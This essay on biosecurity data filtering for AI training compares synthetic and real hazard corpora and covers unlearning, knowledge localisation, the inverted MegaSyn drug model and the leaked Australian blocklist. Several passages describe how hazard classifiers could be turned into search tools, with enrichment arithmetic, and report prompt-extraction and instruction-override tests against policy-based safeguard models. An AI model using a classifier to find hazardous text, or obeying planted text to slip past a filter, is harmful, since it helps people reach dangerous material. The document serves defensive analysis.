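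The WMDP papers again had an advantage on the biology questions, but the synthetic textbook also did worse in a later experiment. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) again applied RMU to Llama 3. Using the textbook cut the model's accuracy on the biology questions to 33.0 per cent, but it also cut the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 63.8 to 45.0. With the WMDP papers, the general knowledge score fell to 59.1.

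These experiments all concern unlearning. A pretraining filter instead has to pick dangerous documents out of hundreds of millions, many of them harmless pages on nearly the same subject. A corpus good enough for unlearning could still produce a classifier that mislabels documents as dangerous or harmless.

### Synthetic text in Anthropic's filter experiment

In Anthropic's experiment with a pretraining filter, Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the harmful documents, a version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. For the harmless ones, Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

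The post gives less detail about the training examples for the classifier the team finally chose. It mentions labelled harmful and harmless data and refers readers to Anthropic's earlier work on constitutional classifiers. In that work, language models generated the training examples from a written constitution, so this classifier probably learned from synthetic text too.

The team compared six methods:

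| Method | How it judged a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learned from labelled examples |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied the written constitution |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model trained on harmful text predicted the document much better than an ordinary model did |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, with harmful documents in the model's prompt |
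| FastText | A very cheap classifier learned from pairs of neighbouring words |
| Named entities | A search measured how densely listed names occurred |

The team scored all of them except the named-entity search by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining collection, so the team ran the small fine-tuned classifier instead and tried adding Sonnet as a second check.

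The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on data that passed both classifiers did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones Sonnet had classified so well. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to specify in a prompt. Sonnet also had an advantage in the synthetic test because it had written the text it was classifying. A developer who relied on the synthetic scores would have picked the wrong filter.

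With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The advertised 33 per cent is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The team trained models from scratch on real documents with and without the filter, so the result is evidence that the filter found relevant text. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with extensive knowledge of the subject. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove. This checked the classifier's precision but could not reveal dangerous documents it had missed.

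### Medicine and biology as practice subjects

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which is enough to learn a testable amount of medicine. Biology was the neighbouring subject that the filter was supposed to spare.

The choice let them measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size, and both token filtering and document filtering had more effect on larger models. Their largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

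They could also add labelling errors on purpose. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold made up for a poor classifier but sacrificed some harmless knowledge. Developers of weapons filters need to know how much labelling errors matter, but this would be hard to measure on weapons text itself, because experts disagree about the correct labels and few people are allowed to see the documents.

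A shared harmless subject also makes results easier to compare. Glarou and Jaggi used the same web collection, target and kind of attack as Rathi and Radford, so they could test their own method directly against token filtering. Other teams could not make that comparison if the corpus were secret.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an even more artificial subject. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They could label the stories perfectly because the language of each one was clear. They then hid a known share of the labels to test what happens when a developer misses some of the unwanted text.

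Their method, knowledge localisation, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject before training. Texts labelled with that subject change only the reserved part, and texts labelled as safe train the rest to work without it. Unlabelled texts can change any part of the network, but in practice those on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved part. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

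For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared localisation with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At the same level of general knowledge, localisation left the model worse at biology than either filter did, though it made training about 6 per cent less efficient. Fine-tuning the models on biology until each matched an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens after localisation or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after unlearning with RMU.

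A developer using localisation would still need the dangerous text, because the model has to train on it. The weights would also contain the knowledge until someone zeroed the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a developer could keep the full version for trusted medical or biosecurity researchers, but the developer would also have to protect that version from theft. Glarou and Jaggi's method has a similar drawback. It repeatedly trains the model against a selection of the removed documents, so the developer has to keep them. Experiments that use medical articles as a stand-in don't reveal this problem, because those articles are safe to keep.

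### The generator has to know the subject

A language model can't write good examples of something it knows little about. Xu and colleagues had the model write the forget corpus for its own unlearning, so that the text would match what it knew. In biology, where Llama 3 started with 71.1 per cent accuracy, its own corpus lowered accuracy further than the WMDP papers did with all three unlearning methods tested. In cybersecurity, where it started with only 47.2 per cent, the WMDP corpus worked better with all three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity.

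Gaps in the generator's knowledge matter more for filtering than for unlearning. For unlearning, one can reasonably argue that a subject the generator barely knows is no danger in that model. But a filter protects models that don't exist yet, and a larger model may learn from documents that taught the generator little. Examples written by last year's model could therefore leave out the material that matters most in next year's.

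Refusals are a related problem, because commercial models are supposed to decline the most dangerous requests, and a developer who depends on them may end up with a corpus full of general background. Anthropic avoided this by using an internal version that does not refuse, which small developers usually can't get from a leading company. They could use a permissive open-weight model instead, though its knowledge would be weaker. Zhu and colleagues found that this sometimes works. Mistral wrote forget corpora as good as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biology corpus.

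A classifier may not need very accurate examples of dangerous text. It has to learn what such text is about and how it differs from harmless text, and it could learn this almost as well from a passage with a wrong quantity or a missing step as from a correct one. If so, developers could deliberately use flawed examples that would be of little help to someone who stole the dataset. This is less promising when specific details make a text dangerous, because a flawed passage might then look the same as a harmless one.

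### The output can be a new hazard

A generator that works well produces the kind of collection that the developer wanted to avoid. The synthetic version may even be more convenient than the original, because research papers are written for trained readers and mix the important parts with other findings, while a synthetic textbook explains its subject in order and at a chosen level. Zhu and colleagues publicly released their code and dataset. The dataset probably adds little risk, since it consists of separate sentences from a small commercial model that anyone could have asked about the same subjects. The code is a template hazard, and its output will become more informative as people run it with better models.

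Publishing synthetic examples adds little risk when the generator is public, because people could already get the same knowledge from it. This is the usual defence, but it does not apply to Anthropic's harmful test documents, which came from a model that outsiders cannot use. The post explains how the team made the documents but does not include any of them, which seems the right choice.

A practical advantage of synthetic text over a collected corpus is that a developer can generate it on an isolated machine, train the classifier there, delete the text and generate more when needed. Nobody has to store it for years or send it to hundreds of applicants. The generator and its instructions still need protection, but a page of instructions is easier to guard than a large archive. Synthetic examples can also help organisations that aren't allowed to show each other real ones. Anthropic and the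 US government used synthetic prompts when they developed a nuclear classifier.

### Real documents are messier

Language models asked for a document about a dangerous subject tend to write one that is plainly about that subject, but on the web, relevant text often appears in unexpected places. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, traced the text of songs and books through large training collections. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one collection. Their examples of documents containing its lyrics include a computer program, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. Some new songs partly matched older text, in one case because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

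They then tried to stop models from reciting 50 chosen works, using forget corpora assembled by searching for matching text. With one such search, the number of passages six models could recite fell by an average of 21 per cent for the chosen works and 23 per cent for works the models were supposed to keep. Reciting lyrics is a different ability from understanding a laboratory method, so the figures do not apply to technical knowledge. But technical knowledge also appears in forum answers, student theses and manuals on other subjects, where a classifier trained on tidy textbook chapters may not recognise it.

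Developers can vary the format of their examples, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but that helps only with the formats they anticipate. Having models label more data will not necessarily help with the rest. Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, and it was better than the weak one at classifying single tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents.

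A test can miss the same material as the filter it is meant to check. Glarou and Jaggi point out that one classifier both filtered their training data and decided which documents counted as medical in part of their evaluation. If it missed some branch of medicine, that branch would stay in the training data and that part of the evaluation would not show it. They therefore also used outside collections and medical exams. The same problem arises when a developer uses the same model to write training examples and test documents.

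### From a broad subject to a narrow one

Medicine is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and removing all of it takes little precision. To do this, Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training text. Weapons-relevant knowledge is much rarer and is mixed with legitimate biology that a developer wants to keep. Shilov and colleagues say that even biology articles, which make up 3.7 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, are probably more common than dangerous text is in real training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

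Classifier scores also suggest that medical text is easier to recognise than the text the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was built to detect. Rathi and Radford reached an F1 of 0.94 when they sorted medical from other documents. Shilov and colleagues note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had 44 per cent precision at 98 per cent recall, which works out to an F1 of about 0.61. The comparison is rough because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted many false alarms and used different test documents.

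An average over a broad subject can also hide a failure in one part of it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. On average, the filtered models were worse with viral proteins and about as good with others. But in the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in one test, and some families showed almost no effect in another. Most of the loss was outside the group of viruses that worried the team most. The unfiltered models had been best at the family that suffered most, so they had more ability to lose there. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the filter more useful than it was.

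Some evidence suggests that methods carry over to subjects closer to the real hazard. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used open scientific literature on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with a rare programming language. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. The paper also found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, in a series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced an earlier form of knowledge localisation, reported a test in which researchers labelled virology terms and then measured the model's loss on papers from the WMDP biology corpus. Loss rose by 0.182 on those papers and by 0.032 on ordinary web text, so labels for a general subject did affect a more specialised one.

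All of these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. Running experiments on medicine with much larger models could detect such a reversal, and would be one of the best uses of a harmless subject.

### A fair comparison would still need some real text

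None of these teams trained one pretraining filter on synthetic examples and another on real dangerous documents, then compared the resulting models. The unlearning experiments come closest, but they compare synthetic text with the WMDP papers, which are also proxy data. Anthropic's experiment shows that a classifier can do well on synthetic documents and badly on real ones, but it doesn't show how a classifier trained on real documents would have done.

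A developer could first compare the two kinds of training data on a fairly harmless subject, by training the same classifier once on synthetic text and once on the WMDP corpus. Both versions would run on the same web pages, and experts would mark a sample of what each one caught and missed. If the synthetic version did nearly as well, there would be much less reason to assemble a large corpus for a more dangerous subject.

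Before relying on the filter there, the developer would still have to test it on real examples, but would not need many. With 200 dangerous documents that resemble those on the web, a measured recall of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Experts could keep these documents on one isolated computer and report only the scores. The WMDP biology corpus is more than a hundred times that size, so synthetic data could make the collection of real dangerous documents much smaller. The developer would have to find the 200 documents without relying on the classifier being tested, because otherwise the sample would leave out the documents it misses.

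## The inverted toxicity predictor: using a detector to find or produce what it detects

A developer who trains a hazard classifier on synthetic text can delete the text afterwards, but still has the classifier. Its owner can use the scores to discard dangerous documents or to collect them. The best-known warning about this comes from chemistry, where scientists at a small American drug company reported in 2022 that they had set their software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and that it produced thousands of candidates within hours.

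### Forty thousand molecules

The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it was invited in 2020 to speak at a Swiss conference on how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, decided to find out using the company's software, MegaSyn.

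MegaSyn combines a generator, which proposes molecules, with models that predict each molecule's effects in the body. A molecule normally gains points for a predicted effect on a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity, and the scores steer the generator's next proposals. Urbina and Ekins changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points, and aimed the search at molecules resembling a known nerve agent. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' scoring threshold. These included several known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of those nerve agents. Many of the others were new, and the models predicted that some would be more toxic than the original agent.

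The scientists stopped because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They made none of the molecules and did not use software to work out which ones a chemist could make. Urbina and colleagues then published a commentary without the list of molecules or the details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see those details. They also briefed the White House science office. They recommended providing access to similar tools through an online service. Ekins suggested that the owner of such a service could vet users, limit how many molecules each could request and return only those with low predicted toxicity.

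Leaving out the details may not have hindered anyone much. The central step can be described in one sentence, and the team acknowledged that its generator resembled freely available software, which makes the demonstration a template hazard.

### A list of molecules is not a weapon

Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that people can invert such models. He estimated that it would take a few hours and about $100 of rented computing, and thought that practically everyone in the field already knew it was possible. But he considered a real threat from AI-designed chemical weapons very unlikely. He argued that no model can reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and that many drugs that look good on a computer fail later. A weapon also needs physical properties that a toxicity score doesn't measure. He added that governments that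 want chemical weapons already have effective ones to choose from. He feared that the publicity would lead to rules that hinder honest scientists but barely slow a determined state.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

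The sceptics are persuasive about the molecules, since nobody showed that any of the new ones was toxic, let alone practical to make. The claim that everyone already knew the software could be misused is less convincing, because Urbina and colleagues had used computers to look for drugs for decades and admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them. Even if the idea is obvious to anyone who considers it, few people may have done so. Publishing the demonstration therefore created an attention hazard, though it also alerted the owners of similar software that they had something to protect.

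### Classifiers as guides for text

In MegaSyn, the toxicity models scored the generator's attempts, and the generator moved towards higher scores. Researchers had already used classifiers to guide language models for more ordinary purposes. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) guided GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without retraining it. They attached small classifiers to it, some of which were just word lists.

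They tried two methods. In one, GPT-2 wrote several passages and the researchers kept the one that the classifier scored highest. In the other, they used the score to adjust GPT-2's internal state before each word, which made high-scoring continuations more likely. Human readers then judged how many passages had the intended topic or sentiment:

| Method | Intended topic | Intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|
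| No guide | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Keeping the best of several passages | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal state | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Both | 51.7% | 73.7% |

Keeping the best passage doubled the success rate for sentiment but helped little with topics. GPT-2 often wrote positive or negative passages by chance but seldom wrote about the chosen topic, so there were few on-topic passages to select from. A hazard classifier would have the same limitation with a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, since selecting from a thousand answers doesn't help if none of them contains that knowledge. Adjusting the internal state can draw out more of the information a model has learned, but the sentiment classifier had only about a thousand parameters for each attribute, far too few to supply a laboratory method.

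Dathathri and colleagues also steered GPT-2 away from toxic language, reducing the toxic share of its output from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke toxicity. They warned that someone could use the same approach to produce toxic language. *GeDi* (2020) achieved a similar reduction with another form of guidance, and *DExperts* (2021) acknowledged that any such method "runs the risk of dual use". *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a newer method that people could also reverse, but argues that doing so would help an attacker little because the method works on models that only continue a text.

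In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly, using a second model to predict the ratings. A coding mistake flipped the sign of the predicted rating, so the language model was trained to write text that people would rate poorly. The mistake also changed the penalty for straying from natural language in a way that kept the writing fluent. Because the instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished.

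A reader can judge a text's topic, tone and explicitness from the words alone, but not whether a laboratory method works. A toxicity model predicts a property of the molecule, however imperfectly, while a typical hazard classifier identifies what a text is about. A generator guided by such a classifier would produce text that resembles dangerous documents, and much of it might be wrong. Dathathri and colleagues note that pursuing a high score alone soon leads to unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly, so they added a correction to keep the language natural, though it does not make the content more accurate.

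BioTIER's planned tests would need a grader that can tell whether instructions are correct and usable. Such a grader would be a more dangerous guide for a generator than a classifier that only recognises the subject, because its scores would show which attempts were getting closer to something that works. Its owner should therefore guard it more carefully.

### Classifiers as search tools

A detector can also rank an existing collection so that the items it detects come first. Lawyers do this with technology-assisted review, in which a classifier picks out the most important documents in a lawsuit for people to read first. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) describes this method and applies it to content moderation. According to the AI Incident Database, Stanford investigators also used a dataset's own "unsafe" labels to choose which images to check for child abuse material.

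*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this kind of search helps. The OpenAI team needed examples of rare harmful text to train a moderation classifier. Hateful threats appeared in only 0.017 per cent of the user prompts they sampled, or about one in 5,900. In their experiment, an early version of the classifier scored 500,000 samples, and the team chose about 2,000 of them for people to label. They did this three times. The chosen samples contained 10 to 22 times as much text in each harmful category as randomly selected ones. Violent content, for example, made up 9.92 per cent of the chosen samples and 0.48 per cent of the random ones.

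A better classifier could concentrate rare text much more. Suppose someone has 400 million documents, about as many as the *Deep Ignorance* team filtered, and that 1 in 10,000 is hazardous. The classifier has 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 40,000 | 399,960,000 | 400,000,000 |
| Flagged | 36,000 | About 400,000 | About 436,000 |
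| Passed | 4,000 | About 399,560,000 | About 399,564,000 |

The precision is 36,000 out of 435,960, or about 8.3 per cent. Dividing this by the hazardous share of the whole collection gives the enrichment, which is how many times more common hazardous documents are among those flagged:

enrichment = precision / share in the collection ≈ 8.26% / 0.01% ≈ 826

When hazardous documents are this rare, the enrichment is close to the recall divided by the false positive rate, a ratio of 900 here. Markov and colleagues got much lower figures partly because they started with a weak classifier and deliberately included random samples and samples the classifier was unsure about.

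Reading all the flagged documents at ten minutes each would take the searcher about 72,700 hours, or some 36 working years. But someone who wanted just one hazardous document would have to read only about 12 on average, which would take two hours. Without the classifier, they would have to read about 10,000, which would take about 1,700 hours.

The searcher would also need to know enough to recognise a hazardous document and judge whether its information is correct and complete. Many of the 36,000 may repeat one another. The most useful document could be among the 4,000 that the classifier missed, because the score measures resemblance to the training examples, not usefulness to an attacker.

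Someone who has the classifier's weights can also change the threshold. Developers tend to set it low to catch as much hazardous text as possible, but a searcher doesn't need to find all of it. Suppose that a higher threshold reduces recall to 60 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent. The classifier then flags about 64,000 documents, and 24,000 of them, more than one in three, are hazardous.

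The owner could prevent this by keeping the weights private and offering an online service that reports only whether a text passes at the low threshold. OpenAI also provides its moderation classifier as a service. The owner could also limit how much each user submits. At 10,000 documents a day, someone would need about 110 years to search the whole collection. But the same limit would stop a small developer from filtering its training data, because filtering and searching are the same computation on the same documents and differ only in which documents the person keeps. The owner would therefore have to decide whom to trust with large volumes, which brings back the difficulties of gated access.

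### A public model and a private policy

A hazard classifier recognises dangerous knowledge but does not supply it, and people can already ask a general language model to compare documents with a written description. In the example, if documents average 1,000 tokens, running the model on all 400 million would cost $40,000 at the earlier assumed price of ten cents per million tokens. Running it on only the documents the classifier flags would cost about $44. Releasing the classifier would save a searcher most of the $40,000, minus the cost of running the classifier. That saving could matter to an individual but hardly to a state. Many searchers could use an ordinary search engine instead of processing a whole collection.

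OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models for classifying text. A user supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy before giving a verdict. Ordinary classifiers infer a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so developers have to retrain them whenever the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer only has to edit the policy.

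The design also separates the model, which can be shared, from the policy defining what is dangerous, which an organisation may want to keep secret. An ordinary hazard classifier's weights reflect the examples that its makers considered dangerous. OpenAI can give everyone the same gpt-oss-safeguard because each user supplies their own definition of danger. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says the company trained the model without additional biological or cybersecurity data. Users can run it on their own computers, so a sensitive policy never has to leave the organisation that wrote it.

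Organisations can still publish harmless policies. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set intended to protect teenagers, which it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A policy can also work with more than one model. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which aims to stop AI coding agents from leaking confidential data, gave the same policy file to gpt-oss-safeguard and three general-purpose models.

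OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include definitions, criteria and four to six examples, some on each side of the boundary. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page. A page like that on weapons knowledge would be an attention hazard for the same reason as instructions for human annotators. It would need protection, and so would the model's written reasoning, which may quote or paraphrase it.

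OpenAI also tested whether people chatting with the models could extract their private instructions. The larger model passed 99.3 per cent of these tests and the smaller one 86.7 per cent. A filter for pretraining data has no outside users to try this, but a web page could contain an instruction to let the page through. In a related test, users tried to override the models' instructions, and the larger model passed 72.8 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51.2 per cent. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes models that treat the policy as trusted instructions and the material under review as separate, untrusted input. This separation should help but may not prevent every such attack.

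### How well models apply a policy

OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, and that it takes a lot of time and computing power. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then has an internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard review what they flag.

A developer with hundreds of millions of documents would need a similar first stage, so the design doesn't eliminate trained classifiers. But the first classifier could look for a broad subject, such as virology, and its makers could train it on harmless text. The private policy would then separate acceptable virology from dangerous virology. A classifier that finds virology papers would be much less hazardous to publish than one that finds the most dangerous ones.

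This arrangement works only if the model applies the policy well, and there is reason to doubt that it will. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models policies of about 20 rules each and asked which rules a conversation had broken. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5, found the exact set in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 12.9 per cent when the rules interacted and used invented concepts. A filter usually needs only a yes or no, which is easier, but rules about dangerous biology can also contain exceptions and unfamiliar distinctions.

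A test on biology gave worse results. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biotechnology company LatchBio tested six models on 33 dangerous tasks and 40 routine ones. Given a short biosecurity policy, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 8 of the dangerous tasks and 11 of the routine ones. Dangerous tasks made up 42 per cent of those it flagged and 45 per cent of the whole set, so anyone using it to find the dangerous tasks would have done about as well by choosing at random. Shieldstral, a newer model from the French company Mistral that also takes a policy as input, gave the routine tasks a higher average danger rating than the dangerous ones.

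The test was unusually hard because some of the dangerous tasks concealed their purpose and the models had to read raw genetic data as well as prose. The policy was only a few sentences long and lacked the examples that OpenAI recommends. Models of this kind would probably do better at finding web pages that openly discuss a dangerous subject, and larger general models might do better both on the test and at finding such pages.

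Still, the results weaken a common argument for releasing hazard classifiers, that they add no risk because general models can already do the same job. If a specialist classifier identifies disguised or subtle hazards much better than any public model, releasing it gives searchers something new. Other developers have little reason to want a classifier that does no better, except to save computing costs. Before deciding, a developer could run its classifier and the best public models on the same private test set and compare the enrichment each achieves. A small difference would support release, although a searcher could still use the classifier to save money.

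### No documented misuse so far

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, specialists worried mainly about evasion rather than inverted use. They were concerned that attackers could study the weights to design prompts that get past the model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, said the release could help attackers as well as defenders. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined attackers would succeed anyway, so it was useful to give developers something that stops the rest. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected openness to produce stronger defences in the long run. Evasion matters less for a pretraining filter than for a chatbot's safeguards, because most people who wrote the web pages weren't trying to get past a filter.

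There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a released safety classifier to find or produce dangerous text. The closest examples are Urbina and colleagues' deliberate demonstration, which involved molecules, and OpenAI's coding accident, which involved explicit language. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Someone who runs a downloaded classifier on a private computer leaves little trace, and few classifiers for weapons knowledge are public. Even O'Brien and colleagues left theirs out of the *Deep Ignorance* collection. If a classifier's results leaked, they would be easier to use than the classifier itself, because anyone with a web browser could visit the flagged addresses.

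## The leaked Australian blocklist: when a filter's list becomes a directory

In March 2009 someone leaked a list of web addresses that the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) had flagged, and anyone could then try to visit them. ACMA had kept the list since 2000. It could order Australian hosts to take down prohibited pages but had no power over foreign hosts. When people complained about foreign pages, its staff assessed them and sent the addresses of prohibited ones to makers of approved filtering software, which families could choose to install. Nobody else was supposed to see the list. The government was testing a plan to make every internet provider block addresses on a secret list, so critics wanted to know what the existing list contained.

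### The leak and the denial

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, posted 2,395 addresses, according to iTnews' *Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*. ZDNet Australia's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist* reported that the anonymous posters were protesting against fines of $11,000 a day for linking to sites on a list that nobody could check.

Communications minister Stephen Conroy denied that the list was the regulator's. In a press release reproduced by Civil Liberties Australia, he said the leaked list was dated 6 August 2008, when the official one had only 1,061 addresses. He admitted that the two lists shared some addresses, but said that others had never been on the official list. He also warned that any Australian involved in publishing the addresses risked prosecution.

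The denial was probably accurate but misleading. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, had heard that people could extract a list labelled "ACMA" from one of the approved filters, and that it matched the leak. These reports were second-hand, but the dates on the leaked entries also fitted the regulator's published figures. The group concluded that the leaked list was probably the official one plus entries from earlier editions or a software maker's additions.

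Old entries could account for most of the difference. In *ACMA Internet Filter List Leaked* (2009), the campaigner Irene Graham asked whether software makers deleted addresses that the regulator had withdrawn. The regulator sent out 1,812 addresses in 2007 and 1,206 in 2008, including some duplicates, according to its written replies to a Senate committee, *Answers to Senate Estimates Questions on Notice* (2009). A company that added every address from January 2007 and deleted none would have had about 2,500 entries by August 2008.

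Filtering software on a home computer has to check addresses against the list, so every customer has a copy, even if it is scrambled. Running the filter on a provider's network avoids this but can still reveal the list. *Submission to the Department of Broadband, Communications and the Digital Economy* (Suzor, Pappalardo and Graham, 2010), written for Electronic Frontiers Australia, cites research by Richard Clayton of Cambridge University, who found that British Telecom's filter could be used to discover the addresses on Britain's secret blocklist. AI developers have an advantage because they filter training data on their own machines, so users never need the list. They lose much of this advantage if they share the list with other developers.

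### A directory of illegal material

*Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reports that many of the leaked addresses were clearly for child sexual abuse material. *Has Australian list of banned websites been leaked?* (Cluley) compares such a list to a telephone directory of illegal content. Cluley's employer, the security company Sophos, found that its own product already blocked most of the illegal or inappropriate sites, so defenders already knew about most of them, but the leak gave the addresses to everyone else. No figures seem to exist on how many people used the leaked addresses to find abuse material.

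A leaked address does less harm as pages move or disappear. In 2008 the regulator removed 1,048 entries that no longer led to prohibited content, almost as many as the whole list held that August. Many of the leaked addresses probably no longer worked by March 2009. WikiLeaks soon posted a newer version, current to 18 March, which would have been more useful to someone looking for the material.

Technical terms last much longer than web addresses. A search for the word specialists use for a dangerous technique will still turn up relevant papers in ten years, including papers written after the list leaked. An AI developer therefore can't count on a leaked blocklist of terms going out of date.

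### The mistakes that secrecy had hidden

The leaked list also included a dentist's office in Queensland, a dog kennel and a consultancy for school canteens. Kelly Wilson, a manager at the dentist's office, told Gelineau she learned of the listing from a newspaper reporter. The regulator confirmed the listing but gave her no explanation. Hackers had broken into the site more than a year earlier and temporarily redirected visitors to an adult site. Conroy said the hackers had posted child abuse images, according to Associated Press' *Australia says Web blacklist combats child porn* (2009). He also admitted that a site showing work by the photographer Bill Henson had been wrongly blocked because of a "technical issue".

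A software maker may have added some of the harmless entries, so they may not all be the regulator's mistakes. The regulator told the owner of the canteen consultancy that her site was not on its list, but she couldn't check and did not know what to believe. Secrecy also made it hard for the regulator to show that an entry was not its mistake.

Site owners had little chance of finding such mistakes themselves. In a Senate hearing transcribed in *Conroy shifts ground. Film at 11* (2009), an official said the law did not require the regulator to notify foreign hosts. People could challenge a decision, but Senator Scott Ludlam pointed out that they first had to know about it. Even after the leak, checking the entries was legally risky because some led to illegal images.

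Secrecy also hid how broad the list was. Conroy had written that most of it related to child sexual abuse. Suzor and colleagues cite the regulator's evidence that by September 2009, just over half of the entries were "Refused Classification", Australia's category for banned material, and that only a third of those, or roughly one entry in six overall, were child sexual abuse material. Adults could legally view most of the rest.

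An agency may not know about its own mistakes either. In 2013 Australia's financial regulator had a single IP address blocked and accidentally blocked about 250,000 legitimate websites that shared it. Computerworld reported that the agency first realised it had blocked innocent sites when a case involving Melbourne Free University came to light.

An AI filter's mistakes are even less likely to be discovered this way. A paper that a developer removes from its training data stays online, so its author loses no readers and has no reason to complain. The removal harms people who later get a worse answer from the model, but they can't tell that a missing paper was the cause.

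### Warnings that gave al-Qaeda an idea

An address leads straight to the material, but even a general warning can be an attention hazard. The best-documented example is a memo of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, to its military chief, Mohammed Atef. Pita and Gunaratna's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it from an article by the journalist Alan Cullison, who bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from Atef's office. According to the Taipei Times (2002), a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one such computer.

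Writing about chemical and biological weapons, Zawahiri admitted that the group had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". In his account, the enemy had kept warning how easily people could make such weapons from available materials. Peter Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know* prints the same passage.

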